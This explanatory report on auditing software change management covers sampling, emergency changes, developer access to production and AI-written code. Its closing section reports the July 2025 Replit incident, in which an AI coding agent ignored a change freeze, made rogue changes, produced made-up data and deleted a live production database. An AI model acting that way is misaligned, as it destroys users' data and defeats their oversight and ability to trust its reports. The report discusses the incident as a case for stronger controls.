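*AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, covers the same mistake in testing account balances. An auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to select from a source that includes them. For example, to look for sales that a company forgot to record, the auditor can start from the shipping documents. For software, the closest equivalent is evidence from production, such as the log of the tool that installs new versions or the dates on the program files.

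Suppose the manufacturer's installation log has 400 entries for the year and its ticket system has 388 completed requests. The auditor investigates all 12 extra entries. Some may be harmless, for example if the company installed one request in two parts. An installation without a request is a failure of the process, and an auditor who started with the tickets would have missed it. In this case, all 12 are second parts of approved requests.

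The auditor also has to check that the list of 400 changes is complete. GAO suggests verifying the extraction parameters, the settings of the query that produced the list. A query that stops at November 30, leaves out one server or excludes emergency changes will produce a list that looks complete but omits changes. The auditor can watch an administrator run the query, look for gaps in the log's numbering, and check whether each of ten production program files dated this year has an entry.

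These checks make a missing change less likely, but someone who copies a file onto the server by hand may leave nothing in the installation log. To find that kind of change, auditors usually have to compare the live programs with the approved ones.

One list may also cover more than one process. If the purchasing team and the warehouse team approve changes in different ways, auditors can conclude little about either team's process from a clean sample drawn from both. GAO lets auditors treat several systems as one population only if the change process and approvals are consistent across them. Otherwise, auditors need a separate sample for each system.

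### Choosing which changes to check

The auditor decides to check 25 of the 400 changes. One way to choose them is to take every sixteenth entry, since 400 divided by 25 is 16, starting from a random entry among the first 16. This spreads the sample across the whole year. A computer could also pick 25 entries at random.

Samples of about this size have been common. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the national offices of six large audit firms. Most of those that gave figures used a confidence level of 90 to 95 percent, expected to find no deviations, and would accept deviation rates of 5 to 10 percent. This led to samples of 22 to 59 items. The survey is more than ten years old, so the firms may have changed their policies since.

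Five of the six firms also allowed haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system and tries not to favor any. People aren't very good at this, and an auditor may avoid a change with a long, confusing file without noticing. Random selection avoids this bias and takes a few seconds in a spreadsheet.

A random sample is unsuitable for finding out whether a particular control changed, because it may miss the change. To find out whether anyone changed the three-way match, the auditor should look at every recorded change to the match, the shared currency routine and the stored database procedure. The auditor should use the random sample to test whether people generally followed the process.

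### Checking one change

One of the 25 is a correction to the shared currency routine, which has been rounding invoices in Japanese yen incorrectly. The company's file for this change contains these records:

| Step | Date | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Request | March 2 | Purchasing clerk |
| Approval to start work | March 4 | Purchasing manager |
| Programming | March 5 to 9 | Programmer |
| Test results | March 11 | Purchasing tester |
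| Approval to release | March 13 | IT manager |
| Migration to production | March 14 | Release operator |

The auditor first checks that these records describe the same change. The request should match the program the company installed, and GAO wants auditors to be able to trace source code back to the authorized design. An approval for a yen correction doesn't cover a new discount rule the programmer added to the same release.

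The auditor then checks the dates to confirm that management approved the work before programming started, and approved the release after seeing the test results but before migration. If a change migrated on March 14 and the IT manager signed on March 16, the signature could not have stopped a bad change. The auditor would count that as a deviation unless the company's emergency procedure allowed the late approval. The migration date should come from the production log, because anyone can type a false date on a form.

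The people in the table are all different, as the auditor hopes, but this shows only that the programmer did not migrate this change, not that the programmer couldn't have. The PCAOB explains that sampling generally doesn't suit controls that depend mainly on segregation of duties, so the auditor also has to inspect the access lists to see who can install programs in production. Even then, two people can agree to approve each other's work without looking, and the IT Governance Institute warns that any control can be defeated by collusion or by a manager who overrides it.

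The test results are the hardest part to judge. The tester entered four yen invoices, all four came out right, and she signed the form. She didn't run the old cases for the match, although it uses the currency routine. If the auditor has defined a deviation as a missing signature, this change passes. GAO's auditors also consider whether the company used a comprehensive set of test transactions, covering the conditions likely in production. The change fails by that measure because nobody tried an invoice without a receipt.

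Two auditors could check the same 25 files and report different numbers of deviations if they define a deviation differently. GAO requires its auditors to define a deviation when they design the sample, which at least stops them from choosing an easier definition after seeing the results.

### What asking, watching, reading and repeating each prove

An auditor can ask a tester how she works, but she may sincerely say that she always repeats the old test cases when she doesn't. GAO gives more weight to an answer that is specific, in writing, or supported by several people, but like the PCAOB it doesn't accept inquiry alone. Inquiry still helps the auditor decide where to look. For example, if a tester mentions that work gets rushed at the end of each quarter, the auditor can read the files from those periods.

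Watching an employee test a change gives an auditor strong evidence about that change only. The employee is also likely to be more careful than usual while being watched.

Most tests of change management depend on inspecting records, because the auditor can use them to cover changes from the whole year, including those made before the audit began. The records have to come from actual changes, since a procedures manual shows how the company designed the process but not whether anyone followed it.

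To re-perform the test of the yen correction, the auditor would run the ten match cases on the version the company installed on March 14. If the invoice with no receipt is blocked, the auditor knows that the correction didn't cause this error, whatever is recorded on the form. The auditor can also repeat the approval by checking whether the changed lines of code match the request.

An auditor would learn much more from re-performing the tests than from a signature, but re-performance is slow, and by October the company may have replaced the March version several times. So the auditor might inspect all 25 files and re-perform the tests for two or three of the riskiest changes.

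### What 25 clean files prove

Suppose the auditor finds no deviations in the 25 changes. If a fraction *p* of all changes had a deviation, the chance of drawing 25 without one would be about (1 − *p*)^25. Setting this equal to 10 percent gives *p* = 1 − 0.1^(1/25), or about 8.8 percent. The auditor can be 90 percent confident that the deviation rate is below 8.8 percent.

That is 35 changes out of 400. If 35 changes had skipped a required step, the auditor would still have about a 9 percent chance of drawing a sample with none of them. The formula treats the population as unlimited, but this makes little difference here. GAO/CIGIE note that the effect of population size is generally small unless the sample exceeds 10 percent of the population, and 25 is 6.25 percent of 400. An exact calculation lowers the limit from 35 changes to 34.

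A larger sample helps, but slowly:

| Changes checked, no deviations | Upper limit at 90% confidence | Changes out of 400 | Chance of drawing one particular change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.8% | 35 | 6.25% |
| 45 | 5.0% | 20 | 11.25% |
| 60 | 3.8% | 15 | 15% |

GAO and CIGIE use a standard sample of 45 items when auditors expect no deviations and can tolerate a deviation rate of 5 percent. The PCAOB gives an example in which auditors test 60 items and find no deviations, which is enough to conclude with about 95 percent confidence that the deviation rate does not exceed 5 percent.

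If one change out of 400 broke the system, an auditor who checks 25 at random has a 93.75 percent chance of not selecting it. Even if the sample includes that change, the auditor may find every signature in place and pass it. Sampling can find careless habits that affect many changes, but it is close to useless for finding a single disastrous one.

These figures also apply only to the 400 changes on the list. If someone made a 401st change without recording it, it had no chance of being selected, even if the auditor checked all 400 files. No sample of recorded changes can put an upper limit on the number of unrecorded ones. The auditor's evidence about those has to come from the access lists, the completeness checks and the state of the production system.

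### When a change fails

Suppose one of the 25 files has no test results. The tester remembers testing the change but can't find the form. The PCAOB says the auditor should ordinarily count a deviation when a missing record prevents the planned check and no other evidence can replace it. Otherwise, a company could improve its results by losing files that show deviations.

If an auditor finds one deviation in a sample of 25 changes, the best estimate of the deviation rate is 4 percent, or 16 changes out of 400. The upper limit at 90 percent confidence rises to nearly 15 percent, or almost 60 changes. Under GAO/CIGIE's tables, an auditor who finds one deviation in a sample of 45 can no longer assess control risk as low, but may be able to assess it as moderate. With two deviations, the auditor has to conclude that the control isn't working.

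Besides counting deviations, the auditor has to find out why they happened. A form lost when an employee left is a different problem from a manager telling staff to skip tests before a deadline. The PCAOB wants auditors to consider whether a deviation was careless or intentional, and an intentional one ordinarily calls for a broader look at what else may be wrong.

When auditors find deviations in a sample, they can test more items to see whether the first result was bad luck. Two of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed allowed auditors to double the sample and rely on the control if the extra items had no deviations. Another said it typically didn't extend its samples because it would probably just find more deviations.

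GAO/CIGIE generally advise against extending a sample unless the auditor planned for it from the start, because an unplanned extension lowers confidence in the result. Suppose the true deviation rate is 5 percent. A sample of 45 has a 9.9 percent chance of containing no deviations. If the auditor also accepts one deviation in that sample when 45 more items have none, the chance of passing rises to 12.3 percent. The increase is fairly small, but confidence falls below 90 percent, and further extensions would lower it more. An auditor who expects a deviation can plan for one by testing 78 items from the start.

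A compensating control can make up for the failure. If the purchasing manager ran the ten match cases in production every month, she would notice a broken match within weeks, even if nobody had tested the change that broke it. But GAO requires evidence that the monthly check works.

The limit of 35 changes applies to changes with skipped steps, not to software errors. The change with no test form may have worked perfectly, and a complete file doesn't prove that a change was right. A deviation also doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong, since the PCAOB expects misstatements to occur at a lower rate than the deviations that cause them.

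### Changes to settings and data

The installation log usually covers new versions of programs and may omit edits to settings, such as the delivery tolerance. GAO counts changes to configuration settings as changes to the system, so the auditor also needs a list of these edits, preferably from the system's own settings history. For each selected edit, the auditor can look for the same request, approval and test that a code change would need.

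If the system keeps no history, the auditor can compare the current settings with the approved ones. GAO's auditors do this for a selection of settings, though the comparison misses any setting that someone changed and then restored. If the company makes its own comparison every month, the auditor can test that control instead. For a monthly control, GAO suggests checking two to four of the year's 12 months.

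Data can also change outside the ordinary screens. Suppose a nightly job put the wrong date on 3,000 warehouse receipts, and a programmer wrote a short script to correct them directly in the database. The script may have only one ticket and no entry in the installation log, even though it changed 3,000 accounting records. Warehouse staff need to approve the correction as well as the IT manager, because they are responsible for the receipts and know what the dates should be.

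The auditor would want to see the warehouse's approval, a list of the old and new dates, and a count of the records that changed. If the script was supposed to correct 3,000 receipts but altered 3,041, someone should have explained the extra 41 before the company closed its books.

To find scripts like this, the auditor can start with the database's log of privileged accounts, which can edit records directly. GAO has its auditors check that companies log and monitor the use of these accounts, and that the reports managers review are complete. A monthly report that leaves out the database administrator's account would miss some of the most important edits.

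### Automated release pipelines

Many companies now use an automated release pipeline to move programs into production. When a programmer submits a change to a shared code repository, the pipeline runs the company's tests, waits for an approval, builds the new version and installs it. The company can set the pipeline to block any change that fails a test or lacks approval from someone other than its author.

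A rule that the system enforces is an automated control, like the match, so the auditor can try to break it a few times instead of checking a large sample of signatures.

The auditor might ask a programmer to try these in a test copy of the pipeline:

1. Submit a change and approve it under the same account. The pipeline should refuse to release it.
2. Submit a change that fails one of the tests, with a valid approval. The pipeline should refuse this too.
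3. Get approval for a change, add another line of code, and try to release it. The pipeline should ask for a new approval.
4. Submit a change that passes the tests and has an approval from someone else. The pipeline should release it.

The third attempt is easy to forget. If an approval still counts after the code changes, a programmer can show the reviewer one version and release another, and the records will still show an approval.

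Next, the auditor has to find out who can change the approval rule. GAO tells auditors to inspect the settings and access lists of the tools that companies use to develop software and manage its configuration. Suppose four administrators can switch off the rule, and two of them also write code. Those two can release their own code without approval. The auditor would look through the history of the rule's settings for any period when it was off, and check that the administrators can't edit that history.

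Companies usually also have a way to bypass the pipeline if it fails during an outage. The auditor needs a list of every bypass. If six of 400 releases bypassed the pipeline, the rule covered only the other 394, and it's worth checking all six to see who made the change, why, and who reviewed it afterwards. The list is useful only if every bypass leaves a record, and an administrator who can copy a program directly onto the server might not leave one.

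Pipelines also help auditors by storing each change's author, approver, test result and release time in machine-readable form. GAO notes that automated tools make it possible to test every item in a population. The auditor can compare the author and approver of each of the 400 changes in a few minutes. If none match, the possible error rate of 8.8 percent that remained after sampling no longer applies to that check, because every change has been tested.

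Software can only check what the pipeline recorded. It can establish that another account approved every change, but not that the person using that account read the code. Programmers can also edit the tests. If a change breaks a test, its author may be able to delete the test in the same submission, and the pipeline will then report that all tests passed. The auditor should therefore check whether changes to the tests and to the pipeline's instructions need approval from someone who understands them.

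### Changes written by AI agents

AI coding agents can write a change from a short instruction, run the tests and submit the result. GAO's June 2026 criteria for authorizing, testing and approving changes still apply, because none depends on whether a person wrote the code. But the same approval record may be weaker evidence when an agent wrote it.

If an AI agent submits code under its own account, the programmer who instructed it can approve the result. The pipeline records two accounts, so the change appears to meet the rule that the author and approver must be different, even though only one person was involved. The company could fix this by treating whoever instructed the agent as the author and requiring approval from someone else. If a second agent approves the change, there may be no human judgment in the process, and the auditor should treat the approval as another automated test.

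ISACA, the professional body for IT auditors, published advice in 2025 on controlling changes to AI models, such as those that detect fraud. The advice doesn't cover code that agents write, but some of its concerns apply there too. ISACA warns that teams may stop reviewing a model's decisions critically because they assume the model is right. Similarly, a reviewer who has approved a hundred good changes from an agent could easily start to skim the next one.

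ISACA also wants companies to record which version of a model produced an output and what input it received. For AI-written code, a similar record would include the agent's version, the instruction it received and the code it submitted. The auditor could then compare the instruction with the approved request. If the purchasing department asked for a tolerance on deliveries and the programmer asked the agent for a tolerance on prices, the code may follow the instruction but not meet the request.

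The agent's own tests may not catch its misunderstandings. If it wrongly treats a missing receipt as a difference of zero, it may also write a test that expects the invoice to pass. ISACA recommends testing updated models on known data and scenarios, which makes sense here too. The ten match cases should come from people who know how purchasing works, and the agent should not be able to edit them.

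Human approval means little unless the approver understands the change. GAO already expects auditors to consider whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do it. The auditor could pick a few AI-written changes and ask the approver what each one does and how it might affect the match. If the approver answers that a change looked fine and the tests passed, that suggests the tests were the real control.

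Approvers also need enough time to review each change. Suppose agents help the manufacturer increase its output from 400 changes a year to 4,000. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take more than 1,300 hours, most of one person's working year. If the company hasn't made that time available, the reviews are probably getting shorter. The pipeline's records may show this directly, for instance if someone approved 300 lines of code after 40 seconds.

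Sampling also becomes less informative. A sample of 25 files with no deviations still gives an upper limit of 8.8 percent on the deviation rate, but that is now about 350 of the 4,000 changes, and the chance of drawing one particular bad change falls to 0.6 percent. To bring the limit back to 35 changes, the auditor would have to check about 250 files. Software could compare the authors and approvers of all 4,000 changes, but somebody would still have to read the code to judge whether the approvals were sound.

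## Emergency changes

An emergency change goes into production before the company has finished the normal approvals or tests, usually because something has stopped working. The yen correction took 12 days from request to migration, which was fine for a rounding error. If the purchasing program crashes during the nightly payment run, the manufacturer can't wait 12 days to pay its suppliers.

A company without an official fast path for urgent changes will still have emergencies. Someone will copy a fix onto the server, and there may be no record of it. But a fast path also weakens the auditor's evidence, because a review two days after the change can't stop a bad fix from processing invoices, as ordinary testing can. The people making the change are also tired and in a hurry, and GAO warns that emergency changes often involve tools or methods that give much broader access than people normally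 need.

### A sound procedure

Suppose the payment run stops at 1:40 a.m. because the three-way match crashes on an invoice with no currency code. The manager on call declares an emergency and opens a ticket. The company needs to have defined in advance what counts as an emergency, such as an outage that stops payments or a serious security hole. The programmer who will write the fix shouldn't decide whether the situation qualifies.

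The programmer then gets into production through an emergency account, sometimes called a firecall ID, which the manufacturer has set to expire after four hours. GAO's auditors consider whether the company has documented when people may use such accounts and what they may do with them, and whether it keeps a complete list of who may use them. EU rules for financial firms require them to limit shared accounts as far as possible, so that they can trace each action to a person. If three programmers know the same emergency password, the log will show that the account edited the match but not who did it. The log must also be stored where the emergency account can't edit it.

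The programmer changes the match so that it skips the currency comparison when the currency code is missing. At 2:20 a.m. the programmer still has time to test three invoices: the one that caused the crash, an ordinary one that should pass, and one that the program should block because it has no receipt. All three tests give the correct result. The manager approves the fix by phone, the programmer keeps a copy of the old version in case the new one fails, and the payment run restarts at 2:35.

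GAO expects a company to put an emergency change through the usual review, testing and approval shortly after making it. The EU rules also require firms to assess and approve emergency changes, including temporary workarounds, after they are made, but set no deadline. The manufacturer allows two working days for this.

On Wednesday a purchasing tester runs the ten match cases, then repeats them with the currency code left blank. An invoice with no code now passes even if its price is wrong, because the program also skips the price comparison. The programmer corrects this by 4 p.m.

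By then the faulty version has processed about 400 invoices, nine of them without a currency code. Someone has to check the prices on those nine, because only approving the corrected code would leave any overpayments in the accounts. The auditor also can't rely on last year's test of the match after 2:35 on Tuesday morning, because the company has used two new versions since then.

The programmer still has to put the fix into the main code, from which the company builds its releases. If Friday's release contains the old match, it will overwrite the fix and the payment run will crash again on the next invoice without a code.

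### What usually goes wrong

Once an emergency fix has payments running again, the approval form is easy to forget because nobody is waiting for it. Even if someone does review the change, rejecting it is awkward when it has been working for two days. Reviewers rarely reject changes beforehand either. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that the committees that approve major changes at financial firms approved more than 90 percent of those they considered, and some rejected none in 2019. Staff may have withdrawn weak proposals before they reached a committee, so the figure doesn't prove that the reviews were superficial, but it gives little reason to expect a strict review after the fact.

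The later review may also examine the wrong thing. The Florida Auditor General's *Florida Accounting Information Resource Subsystem (FLAIR) and Selected Information Technology General Controls* (2026), which covers program changes in general, describes a state department whose managers mistakenly thought that users' reviews after a release would detect unauthorized code. Users who see a screen working can't tell whether the code behind it has an extra line that skips a check. For one of the department's systems, the only developer who could review the code also wrote it. Many companies probably have the same problem during an overnight emergency, even if they have enough reviewers during the day.

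Routine work labelled urgent is hard to spot. A programmer who has missed Friday's release can call a change an emergency and install it that night. If nothing goes wrong, the programmer does it again, and others learn that the emergency label avoids a week's wait for the next release. Requiring an incident number and a senior manager's approval discourages this.

Temporary access can become permanent if somebody has to remember to remove it. Suppose the programmer's access had no expiry time and stayed open for 19 days. The company would have approved four hours of work but allowed nearly three weeks of possible changes. (Developers who have permanent access to production don't need an emergency account at all, which is a separate problem.)

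Fixes also get lost or altered on the way back to the main code. A programmer may retype the fix from memory and get it slightly wrong, so the next release contains a different version from the one the tester approved. If the fix appears to work, people may never run the remaining tests.

### Why a general sample misses the problem

Suppose 40 of the manufacturer's 400 changes this year were emergencies. A random sample of 25 changes would include an average of 2.5 emergencies, and the auditor would have about a 7 percent chance of seeing none.

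Three clean emergency files are weak evidence that the control worked. If 20 of the 40 emergency changes had never received their later approval, the auditor would still have an 11.5 percent chance of picking three that had received it. The clean result for the whole sample adds little, because it is consistent with about 34 deviations among the 400 changes, and all 34 could be emergency changes.

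The Florida Auditor General examined 7 of 79 changes to the state's accounting system and did not intend to project the results statistically. If 8 of the 79 had been emergency changes, a random sample of 7 would have had a 46 percent chance of including none of them.

The solution is to treat emergencies as a separate population and check a larger share of them. GAO suggests inspecting a selection of emergency changes for each relevant system, in addition to a selection of planned ones. With only 40 emergencies, each extra file helps a lot:

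| Emergency files checked, no deviations | Deviations that could remain among the 40, at 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 20 |
| 10 | Up to 7 |
| 15 | Up to 4 |
| 25 | Up to 2 |
| 40 | 0 |

The manufacturer's auditor might check 15 of the 40 emergency changes and 25 of the other 360 changes. That is 15 more files than before, and it lowers the possible deviation rate among emergency changes from one half to one tenth.

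### Testing the emergency changes

The auditor first needs a complete list of the 40 emergency changes. The ticket system might list only 36, because nobody ticked the emergency box for the rest. By comparing approval dates with migration dates in the production log, the auditor can find the other four, which went live before anyone approved them. They belong on the list even though the company didn't label them as emergencies.

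The auditor then looks at how common emergency changes are and whether the number is rising. Suppose there were 16 last year and 40 this year, with 6, 7, 8 and 19 in the four quarters. The jump at the end of the year might come from a failing server, or from a manager who wanted several projects finished by December. A low number may also be misleading, since staff may be recording emergency changes as ordinary ones and filling in the forms later.

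The auditor can check for routine work labelled urgent by comparing the 40 changes with the company's incident records. Suppose 28 match an incident that began before the change. Of the other 12, five are urgent security patches and seven are requests that could have waited, including a new sales report requested three weeks earlier. Those seven skipped normal testing without a good reason, so the auditor should count them as deviations even if all seven were later approved.

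For each of the 15 sampled files, the auditor checks who declared the emergency, what tests the programmer ran that night, and whether the full tests and approval followed within two working days. The auditor also looks for the fix in the main code and in the next release. If three of the 15 never received approval, the best estimate is that eight of all 40 didn't. A computer can check the approval dates for all 40, so that part doesn't need an estimate. The auditor would then check whether any of the unapproved changes affected the match or another control that matters to the accounts.

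Auditors can also compare emergency changes with grants of emergency access. GAO suggests inspecting a selection of emergency account uses and watching staff obtain emergency access to see whether they follow the written procedure. Suppose the system recorded 46 uses of emergency accounts this year, and 37 match an emergency change. The auditor has to explain the other nine. In five, a programmer looked at a problem and changed nothing. Three were data corrections with their own tickets. The last has no ticket, so the auditor reads the log to see what the programmer did.

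The same list records when access began and ended. If a programmer closed the ticket at 3:10 a.m. but the account stayed active for another 19 days, the auditor should examine everything the account did in those days, not just note that the company removed the access late.

### How common emergency changes are and how often they fail

The FCA review has some of the better public data. The regulator analyzed more than a million changes from 2019. It collected 18 measures from 23 firms (eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurance) and full change and incident logs from four other firms.

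The firms made over 33,000 emergency changes, which the FCA puts at 3 to 5 percent of all changes, though the share was almost 20 percent at some firms. An earlier pilot, using 2018 data from four firms that made over 100,000 changes, found an average of 7.5 percent. The manufacturer's 10 percent would therefore be high but not extraordinary.

The wide range is hard to interpret because the firms classified their own changes. A firm that reports 20 percent of its changes as emergencies may have old systems that keep breaking, or staff who have learned that emergency changes go through faster. The FCA did find that firms with more legacy technology tended to make more emergency changes and to have more of them fail.

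On average, 1.5 percent of emergency changes caused a new incident, compared with 1.6 percent of all changes. This is surprising if skipping tests is dangerous, but I wouldn't conclude from a gap of 0.1 percentage points that emergency changes are safer. Among 33,000 changes, the gap is only about 30 incidents. The FCA also gives two totals for incidents caused by changes, 13,767 and nearly 20,000. The larger one may include the four extra firms, but the FCA doesn't explain the difference.

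The FCA suggests that firms may take more care with emergency changes. It also points out that when an emergency fix fails, the original incident may still be open, so staff may not record a new one. That would make emergency changes look safer than they are.

The incidents in these figures are also mostly interruptions or declines in IT services. The faulty match that let nine invoices be paid without a price check didn't interrupt any service, so it might not have been counted. The figures don't show the rates an auditor would most want: how often emergency changes cause accounting errors, how many are approved afterward, and how many are really routine work. The data also come from British financial firms in 2019, so they would be only a rough guide for a manufacturer.

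### Do frequent small releases make the emergency path unnecessary?

Some software teams would say the real problem is a slow normal process. Most firms in the FCA review released changes to their core systems between once a month and once a quarter, which is too infrequent for an urgent fix to wait for the next release. If the manufacturer had had a pipeline that ran all ten match cases in 20 minutes and a second programmer on call to approve the result, Tuesday's fix could have gone through the normal process. If the test cases had included blank currency codes, the pipeline would have caught the price error before any invoice went through. The fix would also have started in the main code, so the next release couldn't have undone it.

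The FCA's evidence gives this argument some support. Firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates. But these firms also tended to have more automation and less legacy technology, either of which could explain the result. Firms that did more of their development with DevOps, in which programmers and operations staff work closely together or as one team, had a slightly higher failure rate, although the FCA considered the sample too small to be conclusive.

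Counting failures per change also favors small releases. If a company puts ten alterations into one release and one is faulty, its failure rate is 100 percent, but releasing them separately would make the rate 10 percent, even though the same fault reaches production. The FCA's measure of success also included the severity and length of incidents, so this can explain only part of the difference.

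A fast pipeline can't handle every emergency. The pipeline itself may be down, the problem may be in the data, or the only other person who understands the program may be asleep. Perhaps 34 of the manufacturer's 40 emergency changes could use the pipeline, which would be a big improvement even though the other six would still have to bypass it.

The auditor would also have to check how the other 34 got through so quickly. If the tests covered the old cases and the second programmer read the code, the company has removed most of the weakness. If the second programmer approved each fix within a minute, the changes are no better reviewed than before and are now much harder to find, because the records show them as normal.

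## Developer access to production and the detection of unauthorized changes

A programmer with permanent access to production can change a live system without declaring an emergency or rushing anyone's approval. Suppose one of the manufacturer's programmers can write to the live server. The programmer adds a line to the three-way match that exempts supplier 7731, a company owned by a cousin, and copies the altered file into production on a Sunday evening. From then on, the manufacturer pays the cousin's company for screws that nobody ordered or received.

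The company's approval process still works, but production no longer runs the approved version. The auditor may find no problems in the 25 files, because this change has no file. Running the ten cases on the live system would reveal the change only if one of the invoices came from supplier 7731.

GAO says that programmers should not be able to migrate code or access production software or data. The audit firm KPMG finds that when poor change management leads to a material weakness, the cause is often a failure to separate development access from production access.

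### Ways around the approvals

Changing data is often easier than replacing a program file. With write access to the database, the programmer could leave the approved program unchanged and enter a false receipt, or replace a supplier's bank account number just before the payment run and restore it afterwards. GAO wants only the system's users, not IT staff, to be able to start transactions and authorize changes to transaction data.

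A programmer with no access to the server may still control the tool that installs programs on it. *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit* (Sathyanarayanan, 2023) describes code repositories where engineers can set the number of required reviewers to zero and release a change alone. The change will appear in the installation log, but it may look like any other release. ISACA advises companies that use Microsoft's Azure DevOps to restrict access to the pipelines and to the pools of machines that carry out releases. KPMG (2026) says companies should consider covering any tool that "enables privileged bypass" in their assessment of internal control.

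Someone with administrator rights over the logs can delete the evidence of a change. GAO therefore wants system and database administrators to have no part in maintaining the logging tools or reviewing the tools' reports.

### Finding changes that nobody approved

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. A company can store the hash of every program it approves and compare it with the hash of the file in production. The comparison would expose the altered match without anyone having to read the code. A hash is also better evidence than a compilation date, which is much easier to falsify.

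The comparison won't find changes to settings or data, or bad code in a release that the company approved. It also fails if the programmer can edit the stored hashes. A monthly comparison will miss an altered file if the programmer restores the approved version before the next check.

Integrity monitoring software repeats the comparison at short intervals, or continuously, and alerts someone when a file changes. If it checks every hour and the programmer swaps the file for 40 minutes during the payment run, there is a one in three chance that no check catches the swap, assuming the timing is random. Someone who knows the schedule can avoid the checks every time. The software also covers only what the company configures it to monitor. If that includes only files on the server, it may miss a change to the stored database procedure that the match uses.

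Too many alerts can also make the software useless. If each of the manufacturer's 400 releases replaces six files, legitimate changes will trigger 2,400 alerts a year, almost ten per working day, and whoever receives them will probably stop reading them. The company can filter out alerts that match an approved release. GAO has its auditors inspect the settings of these tools and check a selection of managers' reviews of the output.

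Reconciling production events with tickets can find more kinds of changes. Each week, someone outside the programming team lists the installations, settings edits and administrator logins, and looks for the ticket behind each one. The Sunday copy would appear as a login without a ticket. But a programmer with a genuine ticket for a new report can log in to install it and edit the match during the same session. The reviewer also has to check when each ticket was opened, because a ticket opened on Monday doesn't authorize work done the day before.

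To find out what someone did after logging in, the company needs a record of the session, which may include keystrokes and file transfers. The reviewer must be independent of the person who logged in and must understand the commands. If the manufacturer has 600 administrator sessions a year, averaging half an hour, watching them all would take 300 hours. A small random sample would probably miss a single bad session, so it's better to start with sessions that took place at odd hours, have no ticket or involve the match. Even a complete recording may show only that the programmer ran a script called "cleanup", so the company must also keep a copy of the script.

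Reconciliation and session reviews both depend on logs. A company can protect its logs by immediately copying each entry to a separate system that another team runs. An administrator may still be able to stop the copying, but can't remove the copies already made. Someone has to notice when entries stop arriving, and GAO expects an alert when logging fails, including when it runs out of storage. The company also has to record the right events. If the log doesn't include database edits, nobody can use it to find a false receipt.

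### Checking whether anyone used the access

In October, the auditor finds that a programmer has had write access to production since January 15. An administrator granted it for a server move and forgot to remove it. The company removes the access on October 9, and the programmer says nobody used it. To check, the auditor does a look-back, which is a search of past records for any use of the access.

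The auditor first has to establish which accounts a programmer could use, and when. A current user list doesn't show who had access earlier in the audit period, so Sathyanarayanan recommends studying the log of all users added and removed during that period. The programmer may also have known a shared administrator password, controlled the account that the pipeline uses for releases, or been able to create new accounts. Searching only for the programmer's name would miss changes made through these other accounts.

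If the search finds nothing, either nobody used the access or the log didn't record it. The auditor can test the log by looking for events known to have happened. If the migration of the yen correction on March 14 appears in the log, it was recording program installations that day. The auditor can do the same for a known database edit and a known settings change. The auditor also has to confirm that the programmer couldn't edit the log.

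Old log entries may no longer exist. If the company keeps logs for 90 days, a review on October 9 can go back only to July 11, leaving 177 days of access without evidence. Comparing the current programs and settings with the approved versions would find only changes that are still in place.

If the log shows two logins, the auditor has to find out what the programmer did in each. The auditor may still reach a favorable conclusion if, for example, the session recordings show the programmer reading an error message and logging out.

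The access control still failed for almost nine months, but a clean look-back can show that nobody used this access to alter the match. The auditor can then rely on the test of the match for the period the logs cover, provided the other general controls worked. For January to July, the auditor needs other evidence. One option is to compare all the invoices from those months with the orders and receipts, and to check a selection of receipts against the carriers' delivery records, which the programmer couldn't edit.

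A look-back is less able to support a favorable opinion on internal control, because the severity of a deficiency depends on what could have happened. Here the company removed the access almost 12 weeks before year-end, so the auditor has time to test the corrected control. If the access had still been open when the auditor discovered it in January, a clean look-back would show only that the programmer hadn't used access that was available on December 31.

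The auditor would then have to ask what would have caught the programmer. A weekly reconciliation that the company carried out all year might have, but a search that someone first ran in January could not have, however thorough it was.

In *GAIT for IT General Control Deficiency Assessment*, the Institute of Internal Auditors expects a company to show that the failure of a key control is not a material weakness. The company can argue that the failure had no reasonable possibility of impairing the match, or that other controls would have caught a material error even if the match had stopped working. The institute also wants related failures considered together. A forgotten access right may be a minor problem if the logs are reliable, but it is much harder to defend if programmers can also edit the logs.

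### Firms with only one programmer

A distributor with 30 employees may have one programmer, who writes the changes, installs them and runs the database. To separate these duties, the company would have to hire someone or pay an outside firm. GAO accepts alternatives for organizations with limited resources, such as having a supervisor review the work or monitoring the logs afterwards. Its auditors check that someone properly approved the exception and recently reviewed it, and that the alternative controls work.

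Suppose the programmer's supervisor is the finance manager, who can't read code. Signing a 40-page log every month would achieve very little, but she can do several useful things without reading code:

- Hold the only administrator account for the code repository, so that the programmer can't change the review rules.
- Pay an outside contractor to review and approve each change before its release.
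- Receive an automatic message whenever a new version goes live, and ask about any she didn't expect.
- Reconcile the largest suppliers' statements herself, using copies that come directly from the suppliers.

The messages would meet Sathyanarayanan's minimum standard that more than one person should be aware of every change that reaches production. But the programmer still runs the database and could edit it directly, so the company also needs the supplier statements or a log that the programmer can't alter.

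Losses can also occur before a later review finds an unauthorized change. If the distributor pays suppliers $200,000 a week, it may pay about $800,000 between monthly reviews. The auditor has to consider how much of that could be wrong and whether that amount would be material.

Larger companies use compensating controls too, especially where the same teams write and run the software. Sathyanarayanan doesn't always consider privileged access to both the code repository and production a red flag. Schellman, a firm that assesses service providers' controls, reports heavy use of compensating controls, such as automated and traceable authorization for moving code into production. But a company with 60 programmers can't use a shortage of staff to justify letting one of them release code alone.

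### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's AI coding agent, which writes software from descriptions in ordinary language. Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin had complained of "rogue changes" and made-up data before discovering, on the ninth day, that the agent had deleted a live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database contained data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

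Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. He had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025). Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. Masad called this "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible.

The freeze evidently depended on the agent following instructions, since the agent still had enough access to delete the database. GAO's rule for programmers would have prevented the deletion by denying the agent access to production data. Replit responded by adding much the same control, automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode for planning changes with the agent without risking live code.

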